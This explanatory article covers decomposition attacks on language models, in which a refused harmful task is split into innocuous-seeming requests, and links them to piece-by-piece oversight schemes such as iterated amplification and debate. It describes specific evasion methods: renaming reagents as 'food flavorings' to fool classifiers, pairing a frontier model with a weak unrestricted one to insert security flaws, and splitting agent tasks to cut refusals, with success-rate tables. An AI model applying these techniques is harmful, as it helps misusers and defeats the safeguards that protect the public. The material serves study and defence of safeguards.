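# Harmful tasks split into innocuous subtasks, and what they show about overseeing AI piece by piece

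## Breaking tasks into pieces as a way to oversee AI

Overseeing an AI system by pieces means dividing a large task into small ones, giving each to a person or model that knows little about the rest, and judging each piece separately. AI safety researchers have proposed several schemes of this kind for supervising systems whose finished work no single person could evaluate. People who want to misuse AI also divide tasks. In a decomposition attack, someone completes a job that a language model would refuse by splitting it into requests that each look harmless. The oversight schemes divide work in much the same way, so they may have the weakness that these attacks exploit.

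Breaking tasks into pieces is meant to help developers train models on work that is hard to evaluate. To train a model, a developer needs a training signal, meaning some way to show or score good work. A program can count the points in a game of Go, and a person can label a set of photographs. But *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, which no one person can do or judge by looking at the result. Building the transit system and waiting ten years to see how well it works would be too slow for training. So developers tend to train on a substitute that is easy to measure. User satisfaction, for instance, may track benefit to society well enough at first, but a model trained hard to raise it may learn to manipulate users into giving high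 ratings.

A person who can't judge a whole task may still be able to judge a small part of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to that paper, assumes that a person can name the smaller tasks that make up a larger one and can do the smallest of them unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI's example is defending a computer network, which a person could split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Someone has to think to ask about the interactions, because a worker who knows only about servers has no reason to bring up routers.

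### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification turns this into a training method. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for its public transport. Christiano and colleagues break that question down at some length, and a shortened version of their tree looks like this:

```
Which of the two transit designs is better?
├── Which design is more useful?
│   ├── Which routes and riders does each serve well or badly?
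│   └── How many passengers can each carry?
├── Which design costs less overall?
│   ├── What did comparable projects cost to build?
│   └── What will maintenance cost over the years?
└── What could go wrong with each design?
```

The person at the top reads three answers and decides how to weigh a cheaper network against a better one, without having to forecast ridership or price a tunnel. That decision involves values as well as facts, and the hope is that the model will learn those values from how the person combines the answers.

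Training runs in a loop:

1. A person, H, takes a question and writes a first subquestion. A copy of the current model, X, answers it. H reads the answer, writes the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer. Call this team of H and several copies of X Amplify(X).
2. Since H's time is expensive, a second model, H′, learns from records of H's choices how to write subquestions and combine answers as H would.
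3. H′ and copies of X answer a great many questions, which yields a large set of question-and-answer pairs.
4. The developer trains X on those pairs to give the final answer directly, with no helpers.
5. The improved X goes back into step 1.

At the start X's answers are noise, so H can only answer what a person could answer alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H then has helpers that can handle simple questions, so H can answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. If X copied its target perfectly and H always asked k subquestions, X would match one person after the first round, a person with k assistants after the second, and a hierarchy of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people after n rounds. With three subquestions each time, that is 121 people after five rounds and 29,524 after ten, although nobody ever runs more than one layer of the tree at once. In practice, some accuracy is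 lost on the way up the tree. Christiano and colleagues found that the team of H and its helpers was slightly less accurate at any given depth than X was one level further down, because the team needs several correct answers from below to produce one correct answer.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the loop using a model M and Amp(M), which is a person answering questions with access to M. M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). In the variant the paper examines, the team also inspects M from time to time as it changes.

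Once trained, the model answers in one go, without the tree of subtasks, and may use a method that no person specified. Nearly all the human judgement in the basic scheme therefore goes into making the training answers.

The experimental support from 2018 is thin. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy puzzles. In one, X has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle, and the split is simple because ten shuffles are five shuffles done twice. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 worked splits per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so the results don't show whether people can split messy real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

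On that point they argue by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform their individual members. Amplification requires less than a company does, because the team need not be efficient. If ten copies of X together do ten percent better than one, X can learn from the group. They add that the copies have no office politics or rival interests, which holds only if training has given the copies no aims of their own.

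### People consulting copies of themselves

The limit of this loop is an idealised system that Christiano named HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on without end. In the notation above, HCH is a model X for which X = Amplify(X), so another round of training would not change it.

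This serves as a fairly exact definition of the vague phrase "what this person would conclude with unlimited help", but nobody can build it. A buildable version replaces the perfect copy with a prediction of what the person would say. It can't be more capable than the predictor inside it, and Christiano left open whether it would be as capable. He also saw a tension between safety and usefulness, because the more cautious the person is about what they ask and accept, the less the system can do.

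HCH is useful only if thinking can be divided into short, self-contained tasks. In 2018, Ought, a non-profit research group, was studying whether it can, under the name factored cognition. In its set-up, each question goes to one person in a workspace, who can take notes, reply, or ask further questions. Each further question goes to a different person in a new workspace. People get information only from the question they receive and the answers to the questions they ask. Ought had in mind a limit of about fifteen minutes per person, so that nobody could develop an understanding of the problem that was missing from the written record.

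Workers in this design can know very little. A question about a whole book can't contain the book, so Ought let workers pass along references to large objects without opening them. In many workspaces, a worker would apply an operation to every item on a list without knowing what the items were. Some problems looked hard to handle this way. For example, a student who solves an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook has spent weeks learning the concepts it requires, and it isn't obvious how many workers spending fifteen minutes each could do the same. Ought later built the approach into Elicit, a research assistant. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, it described Elicit's design as supervising the process of reasoning and not just its outcome.

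Ought's safety argument was that any bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Its researchers said this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training on results alone.

Debate is closely related to amplification. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a method in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one debater might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, and they continue until one has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument out of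 an enormous tree of possible ones. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. In amplification, independent copies of a model answer the subquestions and the feedback comes step by step, whereas a debater faces a rival that gains by finding flaws in its argument, and the verdict covers the whole exchange. Irving and colleagues show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited (polynomial) computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The original rules could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced to a polynomial number. Research on debate continues, for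 example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

### The safeguards that language models have now

A decomposition attack has to get past the more ordinary protections on language models that the public can use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers placed around it, and detection after the fact.

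In refusal training, the developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on cases where it should decline. The model itself then decides whether to refuse, based only on what its conversation contains. OpenAI ran its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help with hacking that it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve.

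Filters are separate classifiers that read what the user sends, what the model writes, or both, and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic trains its filters on synthetic examples that it generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version evaluated inputs and outputs separately. Testers exploited this by getting the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that the answer, read by itself, seemed to be about cooking.

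To fix this, Anthropic built a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half, but computing use rose by 50%. To reduce it, the company added a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity, which screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. Anthropic says the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing use and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, says the new classifiers evaluate responses in their full conversational context, whereas the older ones examined outputs in isolation.

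Account-level monitoring lets a provider connect requests that the same user makes in different conversations and on different days. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and has widened the context that its monitoring covers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also claims safer behaviour in severe cases where the harm emerges from the broader context and no single request states it, but gives no figure. OpenAI warns that its extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems.

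### Four roles and two kinds of check

In both amplification and misuse, all the pieces together serve one goal, the whole task. Both involve the same four jobs around that task, but different parties do them.

| Role | What it does | In iterated amplification | When someone misuses a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | Breaks the whole task into pieces | H, later H′ | The user |
| Worker | Answers one piece without the whole task | A copy of X | The model |
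| Combiner | Assembles the answers into a result | H, later H′ | The user |
| Overseer | Approves or blocks | H | The provider's safeguards |

In amplification, one person splits the question, combines the answers and oversees the work. At the top of the tree, that person knows what the question is for, but people further down do not. The fifth person along a branch of Ought's tree also splits and combines, but is working on somebody else's subquestion. In the misuse case, only the user knows the whole task, and the overseer has to infer it from the requests.

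How much the overseer can infer depends on what a check takes into account. A separate check evaluates one piece without the others, so it has to give the same verdict whatever larger task the piece belongs to. A joint check takes several pieces, or their history, into account. The difference is partly one of degree. A filter that reads a question with its answer checks those two texts jointly, but still checks them separately from last week's conversation. Account monitoring also covers last week's conversation, but not activity outside the account.

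If an overseer checks each piece of a task separately and correctly approves every one, can the task as a whole still be harmful?

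## What counts as a decomposition attack

Answers that are each permitted can together reveal something forbidden. Suppose a company lets its staff ask for the total pay of any department or group but forbids revealing what one person earns. Someone who wants to know Ana's salary asks for the total pay of the five people in her department, which is 310,000, and then for the total pay of the four people other than Ana, which is 245,000. The difference, 65,000, is Ana's salary.

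The payroll office followed the rule both times. Neither answer gives Ana's salary, because five people could share 310,000 in many ways and the other total doesn't include her. The asker is both the splitter and the combiner, and does the subtraction on a notepad, which no rule covers. Refusing either question would have protected Ana, but managers often ask for such totals and the office had no reason to refuse.

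### The formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack in one line. An attacker with a harmful goal h sends requests q₁, …, qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ comes from logic and here means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together accomplish the goal, but no single one does. In the payroll case, the goal h is to learn Ana's salary, and k is 2.

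The attacker can mix in unrelated requests without breaking either condition, and Pramod and colleagues include a version in which every second request is padding. They also say that the probability that a message serves h is close to zero if the overseer reads only that message, and approaches one if the overseer has also read the earlier ones. For example, the question about Ana's four colleagues looks unremarkable unless the overseer knows that the same person has just asked about all five.

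Taken strictly, the formula requires only that no single request accomplish h, so a request may still do some lesser harm. This is looser than the usual description of these attacks as a series of innocuous requests. The main worked example from Pramod and colleagues is a 72-message conversation in which the model first commits to something harmful at message 25 and carries out the full goal only at message 68. An overseer who judged each message separately would have had good reason to stop the conversation well before the end. A decomposition attack defeats that kind of overseer only if the overseer would be right to approve every piece, as with the two totals.

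### Mosaic prompts

In research on language models, the idea goes back to Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, who called such attacks mosaic prompts. They start from a filter that lets a text through if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a refusal. They then write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permitted text and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the parts fit together. The user asks for each part in a separate conversation and then applies S without the model's help. However good the filter is, it can guarantee only that each text it passes belongs to P. In a footnote, Glukhov and colleagues point to a very similar loophole that Isaac Asimov described in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Several robots each do something that seems innocent to them, and together they poison a person.

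The attacker has to know S already or find it out, perhaps from the model itself. Someone could ask for any forbidden text one letter at a time, and a model has to produce letters to be useful, but a person who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text. An attack is worth the trouble only if the attacker gets something they didn't already have. The person asking about Ana starts with a staff list and the ability to subtract, and ends up with a number they didn't know.

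The conference version of the paper, *Position* (2024), uses the wider term "compositional threats". The name "decomposition attack" appears in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up by Glukhov and others that automates the process. One language model writes the subquestions and sends them to a second model, then extracts the useful part of each response and adds it to what it has already collected. Many of the subquestions are dual-use, so their answers help with a harmful purpose even though the questions break no rule.

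### Attackers with more than one model

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the attacker several models to choose from. Their threat model, which sets out what the attacker has and wants, consists of:

- A set of models. At each turn the attacker picks one model and writes a prompt for it, having seen all the earlier prompts and outputs.
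- A test for harmful output, r. If an output o is what the attacker wants, r(o) = 1, and otherwise r(o) = 0. The attacker wins as soon as an output passes and loses after N failed turns.
- An attacker who could not produce the output alone. Without this limit, the attacker could write the harmful text and have a model copy it out, and every model would count as open to misuse.

Jones and colleagues expect real attackers to be limited in this way when the misuse has to run automatically, because a person must then fix a single strategy in advance. They expect the same when the models are better at the task than any human.

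Typically the set contains a capable frontier model that refuses harmful requests and a less capable weak model that rarely refuses. For example, a frontier model might refuse to write an insulting wedding speech but agree to write a warm, well-constructed one. A weak model that could never have written a good speech can then replace the compliments with insults. This second request is openly malicious, but the weak model doesn't refuse it. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, the frontier model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model edited a security flaw into it.

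So only the pieces sent to the frontier model have to be innocuous. Glukhov and colleagues considered a single filtered model that must let every piece through, and under their definition the insulting edit would be a forbidden output that the filter should stop. Jones and colleagues allow that edit, which widens the range of tasks an attacker can complete.

They also tried a variant in which the weak model writes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one but aren't parts of it. The frontier model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples when it attempts the original task. This fits the formula of Pramod and colleagues badly, because the three harmless requests make the weak model better at accomplishing the goal but don't accomplish it themselves, even when taken together.

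*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the step of combining the answers in its definition. The attacker asks k permitted questions in unconnected conversations and receives answers x₁, …, xₖ. A composer C, which may be a person or another model, combines them into z = C(x₁, …, xₖ), and the attack succeeds if z belongs to a set of forbidden results. The paper's harmless example is a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Pramod and colleagues instead study conversations in which the model receives every request and carries out the plan itself with tools, so nobody has to combine anything elsewhere.

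These definitions differ on who combines the pieces, whether the pieces must be true parts of the whole task, and whether another worker may do something openly harmful.

### What a valid test needs

To measure these attacks, researchers need tasks for which splitting makes a real difference. Otherwise a successful attack may have a duller explanation.

An attack counts as a decomposition attack only if the safeguarded model would refuse the whole task. If the model would answer the question asked directly, the attacker has no refusal to get around. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. Such a dataset can test a model's knowledge, but not whether an attacker can get past its refusals.

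A weak model must fail at the task alone, or the attacker has no need of the frontier model. Brown and colleagues measure what the frontier model adds as the misuse uplift,

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak),

where r(attack) is the share of tasks that the attack completes and r(weak) is the share that the weak model completes when the attacker simply asks it. If a weak model completes 80 tasks in 100 unaided and the attack completes 85, the uplift is 5 points, however alarming 85 may look. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, checked this condition for their benchmark, DecompBench, with a small Llama model whose refusal training someone had stripped out. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks and completed none of them.

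Each piece must be acceptable by itself, since otherwise the test shows only that a filter missed something it should have caught. Kothamasu and colleagues gave every piece to three guard models, a type of filter, without the whole task or the neighbouring pieces. Each guard model rated about 97% of the pieces harmless. On a sample of 150 pieces, human reviewers agreed with the guard models between 95% and 99% of the time. But some pieces pass partly because their wording hides what they do. For instance, one piece may store an instruction in a file, and a later piece may tell the model to act on the file without repeating what is in it. A guard model that could open the file might well reject the later piece, so the 97% partly measures how well the pieces hide what they do.

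Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used much the same conditions for their tests in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They also specify that a request is "acceptable alone" if a filter should allow it based only on the request itself, with no information for or against the account that sent it.

Brown and colleagues add that a capable model without safeguards must be able to answer the question. If it can't, a failed attack may mean only that the question was too hard or had no clear answer. Few questions meet all these demands. They started with 4,800 model-written questions. Capable models agreed on an answer to 4,042, and safety-trained models refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept only questions that weak models got wrong, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

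How an experiment runs the pieces also matters. Jones and colleagues repeated their splits with one model doing every piece, which let them separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of combining models. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation before each new piece, so the model could not refer back to earlier requests. Only changes to the files and databases it was working on carried over.

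### How it differs from other attacks

Other attacks could also reveal Ana's salary, in ways that call for different defences.

| Attack | How Ana's salary gets out |
|---|---|
| Decomposition | The office gives two permitted totals, and the asker subtracts one from the other |
| Jailbreak | A convincing story persuades the office that its rule doesn't apply today, and it answers "65,000" |
| Gradual escalation | In one long conversation, the asker moves from pay policy to pay bands to senior staff, until answering "65,000" seems a small further step |
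| Disguised wording | The asker gets the office to raise every digit by one, and it answers "76,111" |
| Prompt injection | An outsider hides an instruction in a document that the office is handling for someone else, and the office sends the salary out |
| Collusion | Two clerks both want the salary to get out, and agree to give one total each |

In a jailbreak or a gradual escalation, the office itself eventually states the forbidden fact. An office that never stated that fact would be safe from both, but it would still release the two totals. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction, since no single answer in a decomposition attack needs to be prohibited. Jones and colleagues consider the risk fundamentally different from jailbreaking because it would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the model.

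Escalation needs a single conversation, because each step relies on the one before it. A decomposition attack can use a new conversation or account for each piece, but it can also take place in one conversation, as in the examples from Pramod and colleagues, so the number of conversations isn't enough to tell the two apart.

Disguised wording makes forbidden content hard to recognise. Glukhov and colleagues treat it separately from mosaic prompts, reasoning that a text remains just as forbidden after any rewriting that the reader can undo. For example, a reader who knows the code can recover Ana's salary from 76,111, but 310,000 is not her salary in any code.

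An attacker can combine the two methods. In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider, the model turns a forbidden text into binary digits, and the user asks for one digit in each conversation. The model needs only two permitted answers, one for 0 and one for 1. Sixteen answers would reveal any salary up to 65,535. A check on what users ask could catch these questions, because they have to refer to the forbidden text, but it would not flag a request for a department's total.

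In prompt injection, the user is usually a victim. Someone else plants an instruction in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user. Reading all the user's requests together would not reveal the attack, because the user has done nothing wrong.

A decomposition attack differs from collusion in that the workers don't need to share an aim. They can be well-behaved and unaware of one another, and only the person or model splitting the task needs to know the goal. Pramod and colleagues describe a version in which one coordinating model sends each request to a different model. No single worker's record then contains enough to accomplish the goal, although the coordinator's record contains every request.

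### Two hard cases

Some pieces are facts that anyone can find with a search engine. If Ana's company printed both totals in its annual report, asking the payroll office for them would still satisfy the formal definition, because the two requests together would accomplish the goal and neither would alone. But refusing to answer would protect nobody, and the uplift would be zero. This problem is common. According to Brown and colleagues, internet searches and weak models without safeguards can solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests.

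One of the real cases that Brown and colleagues use to motivate their work raises the same doubt. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could have found out with a search engine. In another of their cases, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and had language models draft their cover letters and answer their interview questions, which a search engine can't do. Whether a subtask matters therefore depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker could easily get elsewhere, and the subtask's topic is a poor guide to that.

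Facts that are already public can still become more dangerous if a model makes them easier to find and fit together. Liao and colleagues prove a theorem that bears on this. Let R be the probability that a model's answers combine into something forbidden, and R* the same probability for answers drawn from the patterns in its training data. If the attacker asks k questions of a similar kind,

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2),

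where Δ now stands for how far the model's answers diverge, on average, from those patterns (the average KL divergence). With five questions, reducing Δ from 0.02 to 0.002 narrows the largest possible gap between R and R* from about 22 percentage points to about 7.

Larger models generally have a smaller Δ, so the theorem puts a tighter limit on how far their risk can be from R*. R* is low if the training data lacks the information needed for a harmful result, and a better model's risk must then be close to that low value. If the information is there but scattered, R* may be high, and a better model can combine pieces that a worse one would have garbled. The theorem limits only the size of the gap, so it doesn't show that every improvement raises the risk.

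The other hard case is a piece that seems innocent when one person asks for it and suspicious when another does. A manager who is moving Ana to a different team may need to know what the remaining four people cost, and would ask for that total in exactly the words an attacker would use. Sun and colleagues included matched benign requests like this in their tests. Their 91 harmful tasks need 365 distinct pieces of functionality in total, and they collected 11,393 benign requests for the same functionality. In their scheme, what a request provides depends on its text, not on who sent it.

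On that view, the request for the four-person total is an acceptable piece no matter who sends it. The payroll office might become suspicious because the asker has a grudge against Ana or asked about all five people a minute ago, but a check of the request alone wouldn't include that evidence.

Even with that evidence, the office may not be able to tell whether an attack has taken place. Suppose two managers each ask for one of the totals. They learn what Ana earns only if they compare answers, and the payroll records are the same whether or not they do. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish requests that a service can link to one another from requests whose answers end up with the same party. They count an attack as successful if one party receives everything the task requires, which can depend on a conversation that the records don't show.

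## How often split tasks get past safeguards

A provider may not be able to tell from its records whether a split attack has taken place, so the best estimates of how often these attacks work come from experiments in which researchers play the attacker. Against models that refuse nearly every harmful task when they see it whole, the more successful split attacks have completed about 40% to 70% of the tasks. The safeguarded model's contribution to that success is less clear, because some of the attackers could do part of the work alone, and splitting a task can also make it easier.

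### Adding a second model

In the flawed-program experiment by Jones and colleagues, a frontier model wrote an ordinary program and a weak model edited a security flaw into it. The experiment separates the effect of splitting a task from the effect of using two models. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the program worked and contained the flaw.

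Each model first tried the whole task in one prompt, then tried both pieces of the split version itself. Finally, the weak models edited programs that a Claude 3 model had written. The table shows the share of tasks completed by four of the five weak models.

| Weak model | Whole task, alone | Split task, alone | Split task, with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
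| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0.0% whether or not the task was split, because the second piece is an open request for a security flaw, which Opus refuses to add. Splitting made little difference to Llama 2 70B alone and lowered the scores of both Mistral models. Nearly all of Llama's improvement when paired with Opus came from having Opus write the program.

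The weak model still has to be good enough to make the edit. Llama 2 13B almost never managed it, even when editing a program written by Opus, and Mixtral gained only 6 percentage points. The jump from 2.0% to 42.7% is the largest Jones and colleagues found among 15 pairs of models, so it isn't typical.

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which attempts had succeeded, because they considered it too expensive to have security experts check 12,000 outputs. They admit that even some of the authors struggled to judge the programs without a model's help. A systematic error by GPT-4 could have shifted all the figures, but the same pattern appeared in a test that the researchers marked by hand. In that test, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew clothed people, and a weaker generator, Stable Diffusion, edited the pictures to make the people nude. The researchers labelled the images in shuffled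 order, without knowing which method had produced each one. For scenes in unrealistic places, such as lunch in space, success rose from 2% to 30%.

Gains were smaller when the attacker couldn't divide the task neatly. In that variant, the frontier model solved harmless tasks that only resembled the harmful one. On 130 tasks that involved writing hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus.

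All these models are now old. Brown and colleagues found that newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse requests for the example scripts that Jones and colleagues published, so an attacker could ask those models for the whole script. Jones and colleagues also made only limited attempts at jailbreaking, and suspected that stronger jailbreaks would have worked on some of their tasks. Their results therefore show that splitting can work, but not that an attacker would choose it over a jailbreak.

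### Splitting compared with jailbreaking

Brown and colleagues compared jailbreaks and split attacks directly, using the 50 multiple-choice biology questions that passed their filters. Each attack could send the target model up to 12 requests per question. Four of the attacks were jailbreaks. In the split attacks, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the pieces, sent them to the target, and chose an answer based on the replies.

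The split attack had two versions. The earlier one follows the method of Jones and colleagues. The improved one uses more pieces and a copy of Qwen further trained to split questions. The training data came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which split 700 ordinary exam questions, including one that asks whether the pupils in a computer class are quiet, noisy, happy or sad. Because the questions were harmless, o3-mini had no reason to refuse, and the skill Qwen learned from them carried over to harmful questions.

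The table shows the percentage of questions that each method got right.

| Target model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Earlier split attack | Improved split attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
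| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, which was the hardest model to jailbreak. The improved attack beat the best jailbreak by 12 points on o3 and by 3 on GPT-4o. The two were about level on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it refused almost as much as GPT-5. Jailbreaks did slightly better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. The limit of 12 requests may have made the jailbreaks less successful, because some normally take many more attempts.

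The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% on GPT-5 overstates how powerful the split attack was. The questions that Brown and colleagues print have four options each, so an attacker could get about 25% right by guessing at random, without using GPT-5. The 1.3% score is far below that because refusals count as wrong answers.

A fairer baseline is the small model working alone. When Qwen wrote the pieces, answered them and combined the answers itself, it got between 27.6% and 33.2% right, depending on the number of pieces. GPT-5 therefore added roughly 17 to 23 points to the improved attack, less than half of the apparent gain.

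GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces. The attack got half the questions right with about half of its material missing, so a better splitter might do better. But the refusals also cast doubt on how innocuous the pieces were, since a model with strong safeguards probably declined many of them because they revealed something about the whole task. An attacker can try to jailbreak the pieces that a model refuses, which raised success from 84% to 87% on an easier set of 126 questions with a small Llama model as the target.

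Brown and colleagues also tested whether splitting improves models' answers in general. On questions from an existing dataset that models do not refuse, splitting gave worse results than asking directly. It helped only on questions the model would otherwise have refused, and accuracy on those questions rose with the number of pieces.

How much an attacker gains also depends on which models they can run without safeguards. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with much larger open-weight models, which anyone can download, in place of the small Qwen:

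- Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right alone and 78% with help from GPT-5.
- Qwen3-235B got 73% right alone and 73% with help from GPT-5. With help from Gemini 2.5, it got 85%.
- Llama 3.1 405B got 34% right alone and 71% with help from GPT-5. It refused many of the direct questions, so part of its gain may have come from avoiding its own refusals.

The result for Qwen3-235B suggests that splitting a task may add nothing once an attacker has an unrestricted model about as good as the safeguarded one. At that point, the safeguarded model's refusals don't protect much either.

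The first set had only 50 questions, so each was worth 2 points, and different questions could easily have moved the scores by several points. The answer key came from agreement among three capable models, not from biologists. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a harmful project. A second set, on cybersecurity, had only 15 questions and showed smaller gains, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

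### Agents that carry out the pieces

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to edit files, query a database or send messages. Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench to test agents in a simulated company with its own code repository, database, file storage and chat system.

The researchers began with a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as reading a table or uploading a file. They then wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of the steps for a particular kind of wrongdoing, and filled in the steps with actions from the catalogue. This produced 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, with tampering with audit records and financial crime making up nearly half. GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine pieces, about six on average.

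The agent received the pieces one by one, with its conversation history cleared each time. An attack counted as successful only if it met every condition on a list, such as the database now containing a certain row. Software checked three quarters of these conditions by inspecting the system. GPT-4o judged the rest, at least in part, and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
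|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declined even one of its pieces, so the agents refused a much smaller share of individual pieces than of split tasks. For six of the seven agents, splitting the tasks reduced refusals from nearly all the attacks to very few.

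Most of the remaining failures were mistakes. Between 68% and 97% of the split tasks that an agent didn't complete failed without any refusal. In one case, an agent kept getting a column name or a value wrong until it ran out of steps. In another, it misread a reply and passed the wrong value to every later piece. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures of this kind, the first error came in the last third of the pieces. By then it had worked through most of the attack, so a failed attempt could still do some damage.

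GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusals explain only part of this. Claude Opus 5 refused 14.6% of the split tasks and failed another 42.7% without refusing. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed these failures to overthinking. But they counted every failure without an explicit refusal as a lack of ability, so an agent could have noticed something odd and quietly left out a step, and they would have scored it as if it had made a mistake. They also ran the larger agents only once, but the small ones three times.

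#### How harmless the pieces were

The claim that these pieces were harmless rests on the guard models' ratings, a sample of which one person checked. Each guard model flagged about 3% of the 1,522 pieces, or between 41 and 53 depending on the model. If each flagged piece belonged to a different task, a provider using one of these models could have interrupted as many as 16% to 21% of the attacks. The agents ran without the guard models, so an attack that a guard model would have stopped could still count as a success.

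Besides hiding sensitive details in files, the splitter opened each attack with a false but plausible business reason for the work, which might make an agent more willing to do a piece. DecompBench therefore measures splitting, disguise and pretext together, and its results don't show how well splitting would work alone.

#### Whether splitting also made the tasks easier

Qwen3-Coder-30B refused only about a quarter of the whole tasks, so refusals were not its main obstacle. Splitting the tasks still doubled its success rate, from 15.7% to 32.0%. GPT-5-mini attempted about 30 of the 253 whole tasks but didn't fully complete any of them. In the split version, GPT-4o had already worked out the order of the steps, so the agent only had to follow them.

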